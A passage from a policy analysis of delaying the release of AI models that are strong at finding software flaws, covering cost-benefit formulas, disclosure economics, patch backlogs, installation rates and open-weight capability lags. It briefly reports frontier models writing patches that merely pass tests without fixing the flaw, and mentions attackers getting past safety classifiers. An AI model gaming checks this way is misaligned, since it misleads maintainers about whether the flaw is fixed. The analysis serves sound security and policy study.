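| Later harm avoided by fixing flaws (F) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Value lost to users | −1.6 | −4.0 | −1.6 |
| **Net gain** | **+0.7** | **−1.1** | **−0.5** |

If attackers are six months behind, a two-month delay is worth its cost. More than half of the benefit comes in the four months after the delay, when the model is on sale with better safeguards and attackers still have nothing comparable.

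Extending the delay to five months turns the gain into a loss. The safeguards block 90% of the harm after two months, so each further month avoids only the remaining 10%, or $0.1 billion. Each further month also adds $0.1 billion in extra fixes but costs users $0.8 billion. Once the safeguards have stopped improving, another month is worth it only if h(1 − b₁) plus the value of that month's fixes is more than v. With these numbers, h would have to exceed $7 billion a month. This supports Anthropic's and OpenAI's decisions to end their main delays when they judged their safeguards ready, unless defenders were fixing flaws much faster than the example assumes.

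If attackers are only two months behind, they stop needing the developer's model just as its better safeguards are ready. The delay still avoids $0.8 billion of harm while it lasts, but users lose twice that, so F would have to be $0.8 billion for the delay to break even. F matters most when rivals are close, because patches also protect against the rivals' models.

The formula also assumes that the developer has to keep the model off the market to improve its safeguards. A company that runs a model on its own servers can install a better classifier after launch. If the safeguards would have reached 90% after two months even with the model on sale, that improvement is not a benefit of the delay, and the gain in the first case falls from +0.7 to −0.5. A developer that cites safeguard work as the reason for a delay should therefore explain why it can't do that work after launch. Two possible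 reasons are that it could not recall the files of an open-weight model and that it might work more slowly once the model was earning money.

### How much harm would justify two months

The break-even level of h makes the net gain zero. For the two-month delay with L = 6, the expression in square brackets equals 2.0, so 2.0h + 0.3 − 1.6 = 0, and h is 0.65. The delay is worth its cost if releasing the model without safeguards would do more than $650 million of harm a month. That is about 1.6% of the world's monthly cybercrime losses, if Anthropic's rough figure of $500 billion a year is right.

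This threshold depends heavily on the safeguards the developer already has. If they blocked 90% from the start and the delay didn't improve them, the bracketed term would be only 0.2, and h would have to reach $6.5 billion a month. The harm needed to justify the same delay would be ten times higher, entirely because of b₀. The jailbreak tests that developers run before a launch are therefore at least as relevant to the decision as the tests of hacking skill.

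### Who pays for the wait

In the formula, v is a loss to society, which can be very different from the developer's lost revenue. Suppose a customer would pay $100 for a month's use of the model and get $150 worth of work out of it, and the computing would cost the developer $40. If there is no substitute, a month's delay costs the developer $60 in profit and the customer $50 in value, so society loses $110. If the customer instead buys a rival's model that has the same price and running cost and does $130 worth of work, the customer loses only $20. The developer still loses $60, but the rival gains it, so society also loses only $20.

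When good substitutes exist, a developer that counts only its own gains and losses will therefore overestimate the cost of a delay. It will also underestimate the benefit, since most victims of an attack have no dealings with it. Suppose the developer would lose $0.5 billion in profit for each month of delay and would bear a tenth of the harm from an attack through lawsuits and lost trust. The two-month delay that gains society $0.7 billion would leave this developer $0.77 billion worse off.

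Economists have studied a similar conflict over software flaws. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models how long a body acting in the public interest should keep a flaw secret while the software's maker prepares a patch. Publishing at once exposes users who have no patch, but if the flaw is never published, the maker can take its time while attackers may find the flaw themselves. In the model, the best policy is a deadline somewhat shorter than the maker would like. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) summarizes an earlier version of the model.

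A software maker wants more time than is good for the public, and an AI developer wants less, for the same reason. Each company pays for the option that is better for the public, while other people get most of the benefit. This is an argument for having someone other than the developer set the length of a delay, or at least check it.

The analogy is weaker for patch deadlines. A deadline works because the software maker knows about the flaw and can fix it. Releasing a hacking model exposes thousands of flaws at once, in products whose makers may not know about them, so the threat of release can't hurry those makers. Ozment also describes a model by Cavusoglu and colleagues in which the best deadline varies with the risk, the users and the difficulty of the patch. If a flaw affects several makers, no deadline in that model guarantees that they will all release a patch.

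### Whether fixing more flaws reduces harm

F may not be positive, because a patch can also do harm. A flaw that nobody else would have found is harmless until the patch reveals it. The hospital that took 180 days to replace its copy of Unbox was in more danger during those days than it would have been if the researcher had kept quiet.

Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, put this argument into a formula. Let p be the chance that an attacker would find the flaw independently. C_pub is the damage by attackers who learn of the flaw when the patch comes out, and C_priv is the damage an attacker could do before then by exploiting it in secret. Disclosing the flaw reduces the expected damage only if

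**p(C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub**

If C_pub is $10 million and C_priv is $5 million, p has to be above 67%. If nearly everyone installs the patch at once, so that C_pub is only $0.2 million, a p of 4% is enough.

Rescorla then looked for signs that researchers were using up the supply of flaws, which would mean that attackers were likely to find the same ones. In a public database of flaws, the rate of discovery for a given piece of software hardly fell over time. On the reading most favourable to depletion, half of the flaws were found in 2.5 years, but the data were also consistent with no depletion. Rescorla concluded there was no good evidence that finding and disclosing flaws reduced break-ins. In a mailing-list discussion the same year, Rescorla acknowledged that the rate of independent rediscovery was still an open question.

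Ozment answered with evidence from Microsoft's security bulletins. Microsoft credited outside finders for 182 flaws from 2002 to 2004, and at least 14 of those flaws (7.7%) had two or three independent finders. This probably understates the rate, because it counts only people who reported the same flaw while Microsoft was still working on a patch.

RAND, an American research organization, later got access to a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) found that outsiders discovered and disclosed 0.87% of such a stockpile within 90 days, about 5.7% within a year, and 40% over the full 14 years of data. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average before its flaw became public. These numbers come from one group of exploit developers and leave out flaws that other attackers found and kept secret.

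Taken at face value, these rates suggest that a two-month head start on fixing flaws would prevent few zero-day attacks, because hardly anyone else finds the same flaw within a year. Ablon and Bogart offer two possible explanations for the low overlap, and both could be true. Flaws may be very hard to find, or there may be so many that two searchers rarely find the same one. If there are that many, an attacker who loses one flaw to a patch can usually find another.

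But these rates come from people searching with different methods. Once a model is released, thousands of people can run it on the same code, and many of them will probably find the same flaws. Ozment lists similar tools as an obvious cause of rediscovery. Even different AI systems sometimes find the same flaw, as Anthropic's and AISLE's did in OpenSSL. If a withheld model finds a flaw easily, the chance that attackers will find it after the model's release is probably far above RAND's 5.7%.

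*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* presents a game-theoretic model in which disclosing flaws can be the best policy only when searching for a zero-day costs a hacker little. Cheap AI searches would meet that condition.

However, AI also makes patches more dangerous. The exploit developers in RAND's data took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit. If a model can do this in a day, owners have much less time to install the patch before attacks begin, and C_pub rises. AI therefore raises both sides of Rescorla's inequality, and whether F is positive depends largely on how quickly owners install patches. If F were −0.3 instead of +0.3, the gain from the two-month delay would shrink from $0.7 billion to $0.1 billion.

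### When both sides search harder

Rescorla's argument is about one flaw at a time. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, considered what happens to the whole supply when attackers and defenders both get better at searching. In their simplest model a system has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender finds and fixes D of them. If neither finds more than N, the attacker can expect to end up with this many zero-days:

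**A × (N − D) / N**

Suppose Unbox has 100 flaws. If each side finds 10, the attacker can expect 9 zero-days, because the two sets hardly overlap. If each side finds 50, the attacker can expect 25. If each finds 90, the attacker can expect only 9 again, because the defender has already fixed most of what the attacker finds. Better tools for everyone help attackers at first and defenders later. In this example, the turning point comes when each side finds half of the flaws.

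This is a reason to let defenders use a model first. If defenders had time to find 80 flaws before attackers could find 50, the attackers would get 10 zero-days instead of 25. In the main formula, trusted access raises F, and it lowers v because defenders lose less. If it raised F to 0.6 and lowered v to 0.7, the two-month delay would gain $1.2 billion instead of $0.7 billion.

Garfinkel and Dafoe did not claim to know where the real world is on this curve. They thought the short-term effect of automated searching was ambiguous. More searching could help attackers at first, but it helps defenders if automated tools tend to find the same flaws. Their simple model assumes that programmers add no new flaws during the search. If programmers, or AI systems writing code for them, add flaws as quickly as defenders remove them, defenders never reach the part of the curve that favours them.

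The model counts only zero-days, which is a more serious limitation for judging a delay. In the model, an attacker can no longer use a flaw once the defender finds it. In practice, the flaw remains usable on every unpatched machine. A defender who has found 90 of 100 flaws but patched only half of the machines is far less safe than the formula implies.

### If someone else will release it anyway

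The most obvious argument against a delay is that a rival will soon release a similar model. The formula accounts for this, so the gain is much smaller when L is two months than when it is six.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that researchers deciding whether to publish should disregard the chance that another group will publish the same discovery. They studied when publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders, with GPT-2 as a main example. They agree that publication matters less if attackers could make the discovery themselves. But they think a researcher should ask which decision would be best if the whole field adopted it, because otherwise every group can justify publishing by saying that another group would, and everyone publishes.

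Under the formula, a two-month delay loses $0.5 billion when attackers are two months behind. If the rival that would have closed the gap also waits two months, L becomes four and the first developer's delay gains $0.1 billion. This calculation leaves out the costs and benefits of the rival's own delay, but it shows that a delay can be worthwhile as part of an agreement even if it would be a mistake for one company acting alone.

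Even so, a developer acting alone has reason to use the actual value of L. If a rival is about to publish an open-weight model regardless, a delay based on what the whole field ought to do will deprive users of just as much benefit and protect hardly anyone. What the whole field ought to do is more useful for writing laws and agreements than for deciding a single release, unless the developer has good reason to think that others will follow its example.

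L differs between attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use new knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. An intelligence service with its own exploit developers may already have much of what the model offers, so its L is close to zero. Some people lack the skill to use a technical paper, but a model that carries out the attack itself can help many of them, so the zone is probably wider for a hacking model than for a publication. Most of h would then come from people of modest skill, for whom L depends on when a cheap and easy alternative appears.

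They concluded that, in general, publishing AI research is more likely to help attackers than publishing software flaws is, because a program is much easier to patch than a habit such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. This conclusion, like the EFF's objection to withholding GPT-2, applies less to a hacking model, because its targets are programs. But patching is easy only when flaws arrive a few at a time, and a hacking model may find thousands. They also deliberately left out benefits unrelated to security, which make up much of v for a general-purpose model.

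### Rare disasters and an uncertain lead

An average like h can depend heavily on a small chance of an enormous loss. If ordinary crime with the unprotected model would cost $0.4 billion a month, the two-month delay loses $0.5 billion. Adding a 1% chance each month of a $60 billion disaster, such as an exploit that spreads by itself through hospitals and banks, raises h by $0.6 billion to $1 billion, and the delay then gains $0.7 billion. The delay breaks even at a chance of about 0.4% a month, or one in 240. A 0.2% chance and a 1% chance therefore lead to opposite decisions, but nobody can reliably tell them apart for something that has never happened.

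A delay for this reason will usually seem unnecessary afterwards. In the example, an immediate release carries roughly a 2.4% chance of disaster over six months, and the delay cuts this to about 0.4%. Even without the delay, there would be no disaster about 98 times out of 100, so the absence of a disaster after a release is poor evidence that the release was safe.

A single figure for the share of harm that safeguards stop is also misleading, because someone able to cause a $60 billion loss is probably more persistent than the average criminal and more likely to get past a classifier. If the improved safeguards stopped only half of the disasters, each month of delay after they were ready would avoid $0.34 billion of harm instead of $0.1 billion. This strengthens the case for waiting, but the harm avoided is still less than the $0.8 billion that users lose in this example. A government might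 reasonably give up more than the average loss from disasters to avoid them, as people do when they buy insurance, and that would favour a longer delay.

If L is at least two months, the gain from a two-month delay is 0.3L − 1.1 billion dollars, so it breaks even when attackers are about 3.7 months behind. If L is equally likely to be two months or six, the expected gain is $0.1 billion.

The developer can also end a delay early. Suppose it plans a two-month delay, but attackers get a comparable model after one. The delay loses $0.9 billion if the developer waits out the second month, but $0.25 billion if it releases at once with half of the planned fixes made. A delay with regular reviews is therefore safer than one with a fixed end date, provided that the developer tracks which models attackers can use. A rival's launch doesn't end the period L if the rival's safeguards keep attackers out.

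## How fast flaws are fixed during a delay

A delay gives defenders a head start, but they benefit only from the flaws they fix before attackers get a comparable model. Fixing a flaw means finding, confirming and reporting it, then writing, shipping and installing a patch. AI has made finding flaws much faster, and flaws now pile up in the later stages.

### From suspected flaw to patch

By 22 May, about six weeks after Project Glasswing began, Anthropic and its partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Most partners had each found hundreds in their own software. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity. Nobody outside these companies knows how many of the 10,000 flaws have been fixed, because partners can fix their own products quietly (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). Mozilla, however, reported that it found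 and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

The public record is much better for open-source software, where Anthropic itself looks for flaws. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard that counts the unchecked crashes and suspected flaws its models have found, called candidates, and tracks their progress toward a patch. Coopersmith's (2026) mailing-list post, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, preserves some of the May figures.

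| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three.

Most candidate flaws never reached a maintainer. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 as real, but Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 reviewed reports. Some of the remaining flaws were already known, and Anthropic lacked the capacity to report many other confirmed flaws. It sent maintainers another 3,225 reports without any outside check.

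In May, Anthropic said that high- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only the 75 flaws that maintainers had patched by then, out of 530 serious ones reported. Anthropic said the number patched was low because most reports were still early in their 90-day disclosure window, some maintainers patch without announcing it, and the reports were adding to an already overloaded system.

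The first reason no longer applied by November, because every window that had opened by 22 May had long since closed. Even if all 629 patches had been for flaws reported by that date, they would have covered only 39% of those flaws. The true share could be a little higher, because Anthropic later removed duplicates from its totals and may have missed some quiet patches. But Anthropic launched Fable 5 only 18 days after the May count, so hardly any of the open-source flaws its models had found could have been patched by then.

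### Why one count is 217 and the other 629

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, published a much harsher assessment on 9 November. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, the public list of hashes for flaws that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. The ledger also held 4,866 flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers and 193 that it had not reported yet, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). The other 2,073 entries were duplicates or had been withdrawn.

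Anthropic had not replied to Poireault's request for comment when the article came out. The dashboard is the closest thing to an answer. It listed 629 patched flaws on the same date, nearly three times VulnCheck's count of 217. Cornelißen compared the two sources and concluded that the 217 are the flaws among the 629 that the ledger labels "fixed".

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts a flaw as patched if a patch landed after the flaw was reported. Its glossary does not define the narrower label. The ledger hides a flaw's details until the disclosure window closes, so a recently patched flaw may still appear there only as reported. If so, about 412 of the 4,866 flaws listed only as reported already had a patch, and around 4,450 did not. Maintainers had patched 12% of the reported flaws by Anthropic's count and 4% by VulnCheck's. Both shares are low after seven months, and neither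 count shows whether anyone has installed the patches.

VulnCheck also compared the 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates, which gives a rate of 0.6%. That rate shows how little of the model's output had led to a confirmed repair, but it is a poor measure of how maintainers are doing, because they can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them.

The number of duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November. Anthropic calls a finding a duplicate when it turns out to be the same bug as another of its own findings, so the increase is not evidence that outsiders found anything. Patrick Garrity, who wrote the review, took it as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. An earlier review by VulnCheck has better evidence that others were finding them. In several cases the patch came out before Anthropic had reported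 the flaw, so the maintainers or another researcher had probably found it independently. These cases weaken Rescorla's argument, which depends on such rediscoveries being rare.

### Overloaded maintainers

Some maintainers asked Anthropic in May to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design patches. By October, Anthropic itself had manually checked about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws and was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity", according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

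The new service scans open-source projects for free at their maintainers' request and sends them reports that no person has reviewed. This shortens Anthropic's queue by leaving the checking to maintainers. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed, and recommends the service to projects that can keep up with the verified reports of serious flaws they already get.

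Even a well-run project can struggle with unreviewed reports. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 published by early November, he had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity, and nine were awaiting a decision. Anthropic's dashboard shows a true positive rate of 94.2%, but that covers only the 17% of candidates that outside firms had reviewed, and it includes flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix.

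Inflated severity ratings make it harder to choose what to fix first. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Anthropic's model rated 91.5% of its findings as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. If the volunteers behind Unbox get 20 reports and 18 are marked urgent, they have to investigate nearly all of them to learn which are actually urgent.

Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public posts, because it was getting so many. This saves its maintainers the work of private disclosure, but attackers can read about the flaws before there is a patch. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*, similar backlogs led to the closure of two programmes that paid people to report flaws, one at curl and one at HackerOne.

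Checking reports carefully before sending them may help get flaws fixed. Cornelißen runs a small AI-assisted search that has reported 120 flaws to 15 open-source projects, which have fixed 80% of them. The search verifies every finding and includes a proof that the maintainer can reproduce. The sample is tiny, and Cornelißen is describing their own service. However, the projects received an average of eight reports each, about the same as Anthropic's average of 7.5, so the number of reports from one sender can't explain the whole difference in results.

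### Companies that fix their own code

Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in its October update, the latest in a series of record monthly batches (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). That is more than twice as many as open-source maintainers had patched from all of Anthropic's reports. The figures are not directly comparable, because Microsoft's total includes flaws found by anyone using any method. But Microsoft has paid engineers who know the code, and it decides when to ship a patch.

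Anthropic saw the same difference among its own customers. In three weeks, companies used its Claude Security tool to patch more than 2,100 flaws, and Anthropic attributed the speed largely to companies fixing their own code. The tool ran on Opus 4.7, which was already on sale, so none of these patches depended on withholding Mythos Preview. A developer claiming credit for fixes made during a delay should exclude those that defenders could have made with an older model.

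The extra patches create work for everyone who runs the software. Microsoft bundles many fixes into each update, so customers don't have to install 1,400 fixes separately, but they still have to test a much larger change before installing it on important machines.

### How long installation takes

Security researchers often describe installation by its half-life, the time it takes owners to fix half of the affected systems. If the pace stays constant, the share fixed after t months with a half-life of H months is

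**1 − 0.5^(t/H)**

Suppose 1,000 companies run the flawed version of Unbox and the half-life is six months. After two months, 206 companies (21%) have installed the patch. After four months, 370 (37%) have. The second two months add only 16 percentage points because fewer unpatched companies are left. Half of the companies have installed the patch after six months, and three quarters have after a year.

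The credit-rating company Moody's published the most recent figures in October 2026. Half of the flaws that attackers were known to exploit were still unfixed 87 days after disclosure, and half of the other flaws were still unfixed after 107 days. The data are from February 2026 and cover flaws disclosed over the previous two years, so they predate Glasswing.

These medians are close to much older ones. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 2* (2019) found that 12 example firms fixed half of their flaws within 90 days, and *Vol. 3* gave a median of 100 days for nearly 300 organizations. Empirical Security's *Remediation Half‑Life* reports a half-life of 159 days across more than 500 firms in the same research series. The table applies the formula to several of these values.

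| Half-life | Fixed after 60 days | Fixed after 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| 87 days (exploited flaws, Moody's) | 38% | 62% |
| 107 days (other flaws, Moody's) | 32% | 54% |
| 159 days (older data, 500 firms) | 23% | 41% |

All of these percentages assume that the patch exists on the first day of the delay. Suppose Mythos Preview had found the flaw in Unbox on 7 April, checking and reporting it took two weeks, and the volunteers needed another two weeks to produce the patch. Owners would have had 35 days to install it before Fable 5 came out, and with a half-life of 107 days, about 20% would have done so. Astra's 27-day delay would have ended a day before the patch was ready. A 120-day delay would have left 92 days for installation, and 45% of owners would have installed the patch.

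Verizon's annual report on data breaches has a shorter median fix time but a worse result overall. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) gives a median of 43 days to fully patch a flaw, up from 32 a year earlier. Verizon studied flaws in a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. The roughly 13,000 organizations in the data fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38% the year before, so the 43-day median presumably covers only the flaws they finished fixing. The data end in October 2025, so AI-assisted searching for flaws can't explain much of the decline.

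The decline seems to come from a growing workload. Verizon used records from the security company Qualys, which count each flaw on each system as a separate instance. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that the median time from detecting an instance to closing it stayed at 9 days. But the number of instances linked to CISA's catalogue grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Organizations closed more instances than ever but still fell behind, with 184 million open four weeks after CISA listed the flaw. If AI multiplies the number of patches, installation could slow further even if security teams work as fast as before.

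### Systems that stay unpatched

The half-life formula underestimates how many flaws stay open over longer periods. With a half-life of 90 days, only 6% should remain after a year, but Cyentia found 18% still open. In the Qualys data, owners had closed 65% of instances four weeks after the listing. At that pace almost none would be left after six months, but about 9%, or roughly 47 million instances, had become a permanent backlog that owners are unlikely to fix soon.

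The curve has this long tail because some systems are harder to patch than others. Owners patch the easy ones first, so the hard ones make up a growing share of those left. Some systems are forgotten, like the hospital's mail server. Others can't be restarted without stopping a production line. A scanner in the same hospital might contain a copy of Unbox that only the manufacturer can replace, and the manufacturer may have gone out of business.

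Suppose 80 of 100 systems have a half-life of one month and the other 20 can't be updated at all. Owners fix 60 systems in the first two months and 15 in the next two, which leaves only five that they can still fix. A longer delay doesn't help the 20 that can't be updated, which need a replacement or some other protection, such as disconnecting them from the internet.

Edge devices, such as routers and firewalls, are among the slowest systems to be fixed, and attackers can reach them easily because they connect an organization's network to the internet. According to SecurityWeek, Verizon's 2025 report found that organizations had fully fixed only about 54% of the edge-device flaws it tracked over the year, despite working hard to fix them.

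### Whether patches help attackers

A patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and many of them exploit it before most owners install the patch. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) covers 332 exploited flaws tracked between late 2024 and mid-2026. Attackers used 36% of them within a day of publication and another 27% within the first week. The security company Rapid7 found a higher first-week share of 71%, according to *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026). If the number of unfixed systems has a half-life of 87 days, owners would have fixed only about 5% of systems within a week.

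Exploitation appears slower in CISA's catalogue. Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, measured a median of 272 days between publication and confirmed exploitation for 1,656 flaws, with a gap of more than a year for 47% of them. However, the catalogue records when CISA confirmed an attack, which may be long after the first one. CrowdSec's data also cover less than two years, so they may miss old flaws that attackers return to much later. The first attacks probably do often come within days, while unpatched systems remain useful targets for years.

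Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* examined 52 prominent flaws with complete timelines and found that attackers were using half of them before public disclosure. Finding flaws earlier can prevent such attacks, but installing patches faster can't.

A case from November shows how quickly publication can attract attackers. VulnCheck published a large share of more than 100 new flaws in OpenEMR, free software for medical records, and put deliberately vulnerable copies online. Baines (2026) reports in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that attackers were exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours. Over 23 days the copies recorded more than 1,000 attacks, but attackers used only six of the new flaws. VulnCheck set up the copies after publication, so it could not have seen whether anyone was using the flaws earlier.

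This is typical, because attackers ignore most flaws. Garrity tracked 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had used two of them. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported a similar rate for AI-discovered flaws in general. Publishing these patches does not seem to have done much harm so far, which counts against the objection. But Heaton's figures suggest it is too early to be sure, since most of the 442 flaws have been public for only a few months.

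Attackers may also turn more patches into exploits once they have a model as good at doing so as Mythos Preview. The worst time to publish a large batch of patches is therefore just before a comparable model becomes available without effective safeguards. System owners who get the patches two months earlier can install many of them before attackers have such a model.

### Patches written by AI

AI can speed up patch writing as well as exploit writing. In August 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Working without human help, the competing systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted and patched 43 of them. AI could therefore already produce many acceptable patches before models reached the level of Mythos Preview.

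Real flaws can be much harder to fix. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 patch six serious, complex flaws, varying the instructions and how freely the models could work. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and did not wrongly change how the program behaved. Both models had a low success rate. The models often fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added a check that passed the tests without removing the underlying problem.

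In Unbox, a patch of this kind might compare the two lengths when a file arrives by email but not when someone uploads it through a web page. The email tests would pass, and the volunteers might mark the flaw as fixed. Attackers who read the patch would then learn about a flaw they could still exploit.

Mierczuk and colleagues conclude that highly automated patching is currently more likely to introduce, hide or leave problems than to fix known flaws. They chose six difficult flaws, so that may be too pessimistic for ordinary ones such as a missing length check, which is much easier to repair. They still recommend AI for patching when skilled engineers who know the code supervise it. In open-source projects, those engineers are usually maintainers who are already overloaded, so AI saves them some of the writing, but they still have to review the patches.

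### Whether a longer delay would help

For open-source software, the main limit on how fast flaws are fixed is the time people need to check reports and review patches. Another 60 days at the pace of May to November would produce about 195 patches, enough for 4% of the 4,458 reported flaws that still lacked one in November. Over the same 60 days, Anthropic would report nearly 1,300 more flaws. A longer delay does little to reduce this backlog unless more people work on it or AI makes each of them much faster.

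Anthropic could change that balance by giving more money to open-source security, since its cash donations were small compared with the credits it offered for running Mythos Preview. A developer that withholds a model to give maintainers time should probably devote a larger share of its support to reviewers and people who can write and test patches. It could also search fewer projects at once and send a tested fix with each report.

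Large companies like Microsoft can produce patches quickly, so how fast their software gets fixed depends on how quickly users install them. A longer delay helps, but each extra month helps less than the one before, and some systems will never get the patch. In the earlier example, extending the delay from 63 to 120 days raised the share of patched Unbox servers from 20% to 45%. Whether that is worth another two months without the model depends on how many attackers would have used the flaw.

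Defenders can reduce risk more during the same delay by fixing the most dangerous flaws first. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) found that real attacks concentrate on a small group of flaws. Suppose 10 flaws out of 100 account for 90% of the expected harm. Fixing those 10 would remove 90% of the harm, while fixing 50 at random would remove only half on average. A low share of fixed flaws, like Glasswing's, could therefore mean a large reduction in risk or hardly any.

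Some organizations predict fairly well which flaws attackers will use, though none do so perfectly. According to Abbasi, owners patched 63.7 million instances in 2025 before CISA listed the flaws as exploited. That was 30% more than in 2024, but the share of all instances patched this early fell from 16.6% to 12.1% because the total grew faster.

Some protections don't depend on a patch. Anthropic advised network owners to tighten default settings, require a second proof of identity at login and keep detailed logs. Once the hospital discovered its forgotten mail server, it could also block the server from the internet in an afternoon.

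## How soon rivals catch up and what the developer gives up

The capability lag is the time a rival takes to match a leading model's level of skill. Defenders run out of time when attackers get a comparable model from another developer. A closed rival such as OpenAI keeps its model on its own servers and can put safeguards on it, so when it launches, the delaying developer mainly loses customers. An open-weight rival such as Z.ai gives attackers a copy that nobody can take back, which ends much of the delay's protection.

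### How far open-weight models trail

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by 4 to 7 months. The lag had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level. It then matched each open-weight model to the closed model with the most similar success rate and counted the months between their releases. It made a similar comparison on simulated networks, including The Last Ones.

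Epoch AI's October estimate, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is based on the group's index of cyber benchmarks. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157) and GPT-5.5 (162), according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Those two GPT models came out in March and April, six or seven months before the estimate. But Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, so AISI's way of counting would give a lag of only four or five months.

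| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Lag | How counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June) | Opus 4.6 (February) | 4 months | Between releases |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 (June) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months | Between releases |
| Mantell and Stewart, index | GLM-5.3 (August) | GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 (March to April) | 6 to 7 months | Back from October |
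| Same scores | GLM-5.3 (August) | GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 (March to April) | 4 to 5 months | Between releases |

A developer considering a delay needs to know the time between a model's release and the release of an open-weight model that matches its hacking skill, because that is how long the developer's model would stay ahead of what attackers can get. Counting back from today instead gives the age of the best hacking skill in any open-weight model, which grows every month until somebody releases a better one.

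AISI's range may be too narrow. On the test network The Last Ones, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking, so DeepSeek's lag there was more than seven months. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has few networks, but attacking a network is closer to a real break-in than the short tasks are.

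Lyptus Research measured the lag by the length of the tasks a model could complete, in human working time. The Decoder reported that open models trailed by about 5.7 months on this measure. Since 2024, the tasks leading models could handle had doubled in length every 5.7 months, so an open model could handle tasks about half as long. Lyptus also found that raising one closed model's allowance from two million tokens to ten million lengthened the tasks it could complete from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At the same rate of doubling, that equals about ten months of progress. If open-weight models benefit as much from extra tokens, an attacker might make up for using an older model by running it for longer.

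Low prices make repeated attempts practical. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make 71 with DeepSeek. The extra attempts would not help if the model got stuck at the same step every time.

Lags in general ability are a poor guide to lags in hacking. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 to be level with a February model in hacking but only with a December model overall. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average general lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, so the general gap grew slightly while the cyber gap AISI measured shrank. The lag also varies by model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated general lags of 93 days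 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 for Amazon Ergo. Attackers can download whichever model is best at hacking, so a developer should measure its lead over that one.

### GLM-5.3

AISI warned in July that its estimate did not predict how soon open-weight models would match the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. July tests of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, suggested that matching them might take a while. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 failed to run code of its choice on any of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, while the best models did so on an average of 20. However, Kimi K3 did take over The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, less than four months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so.

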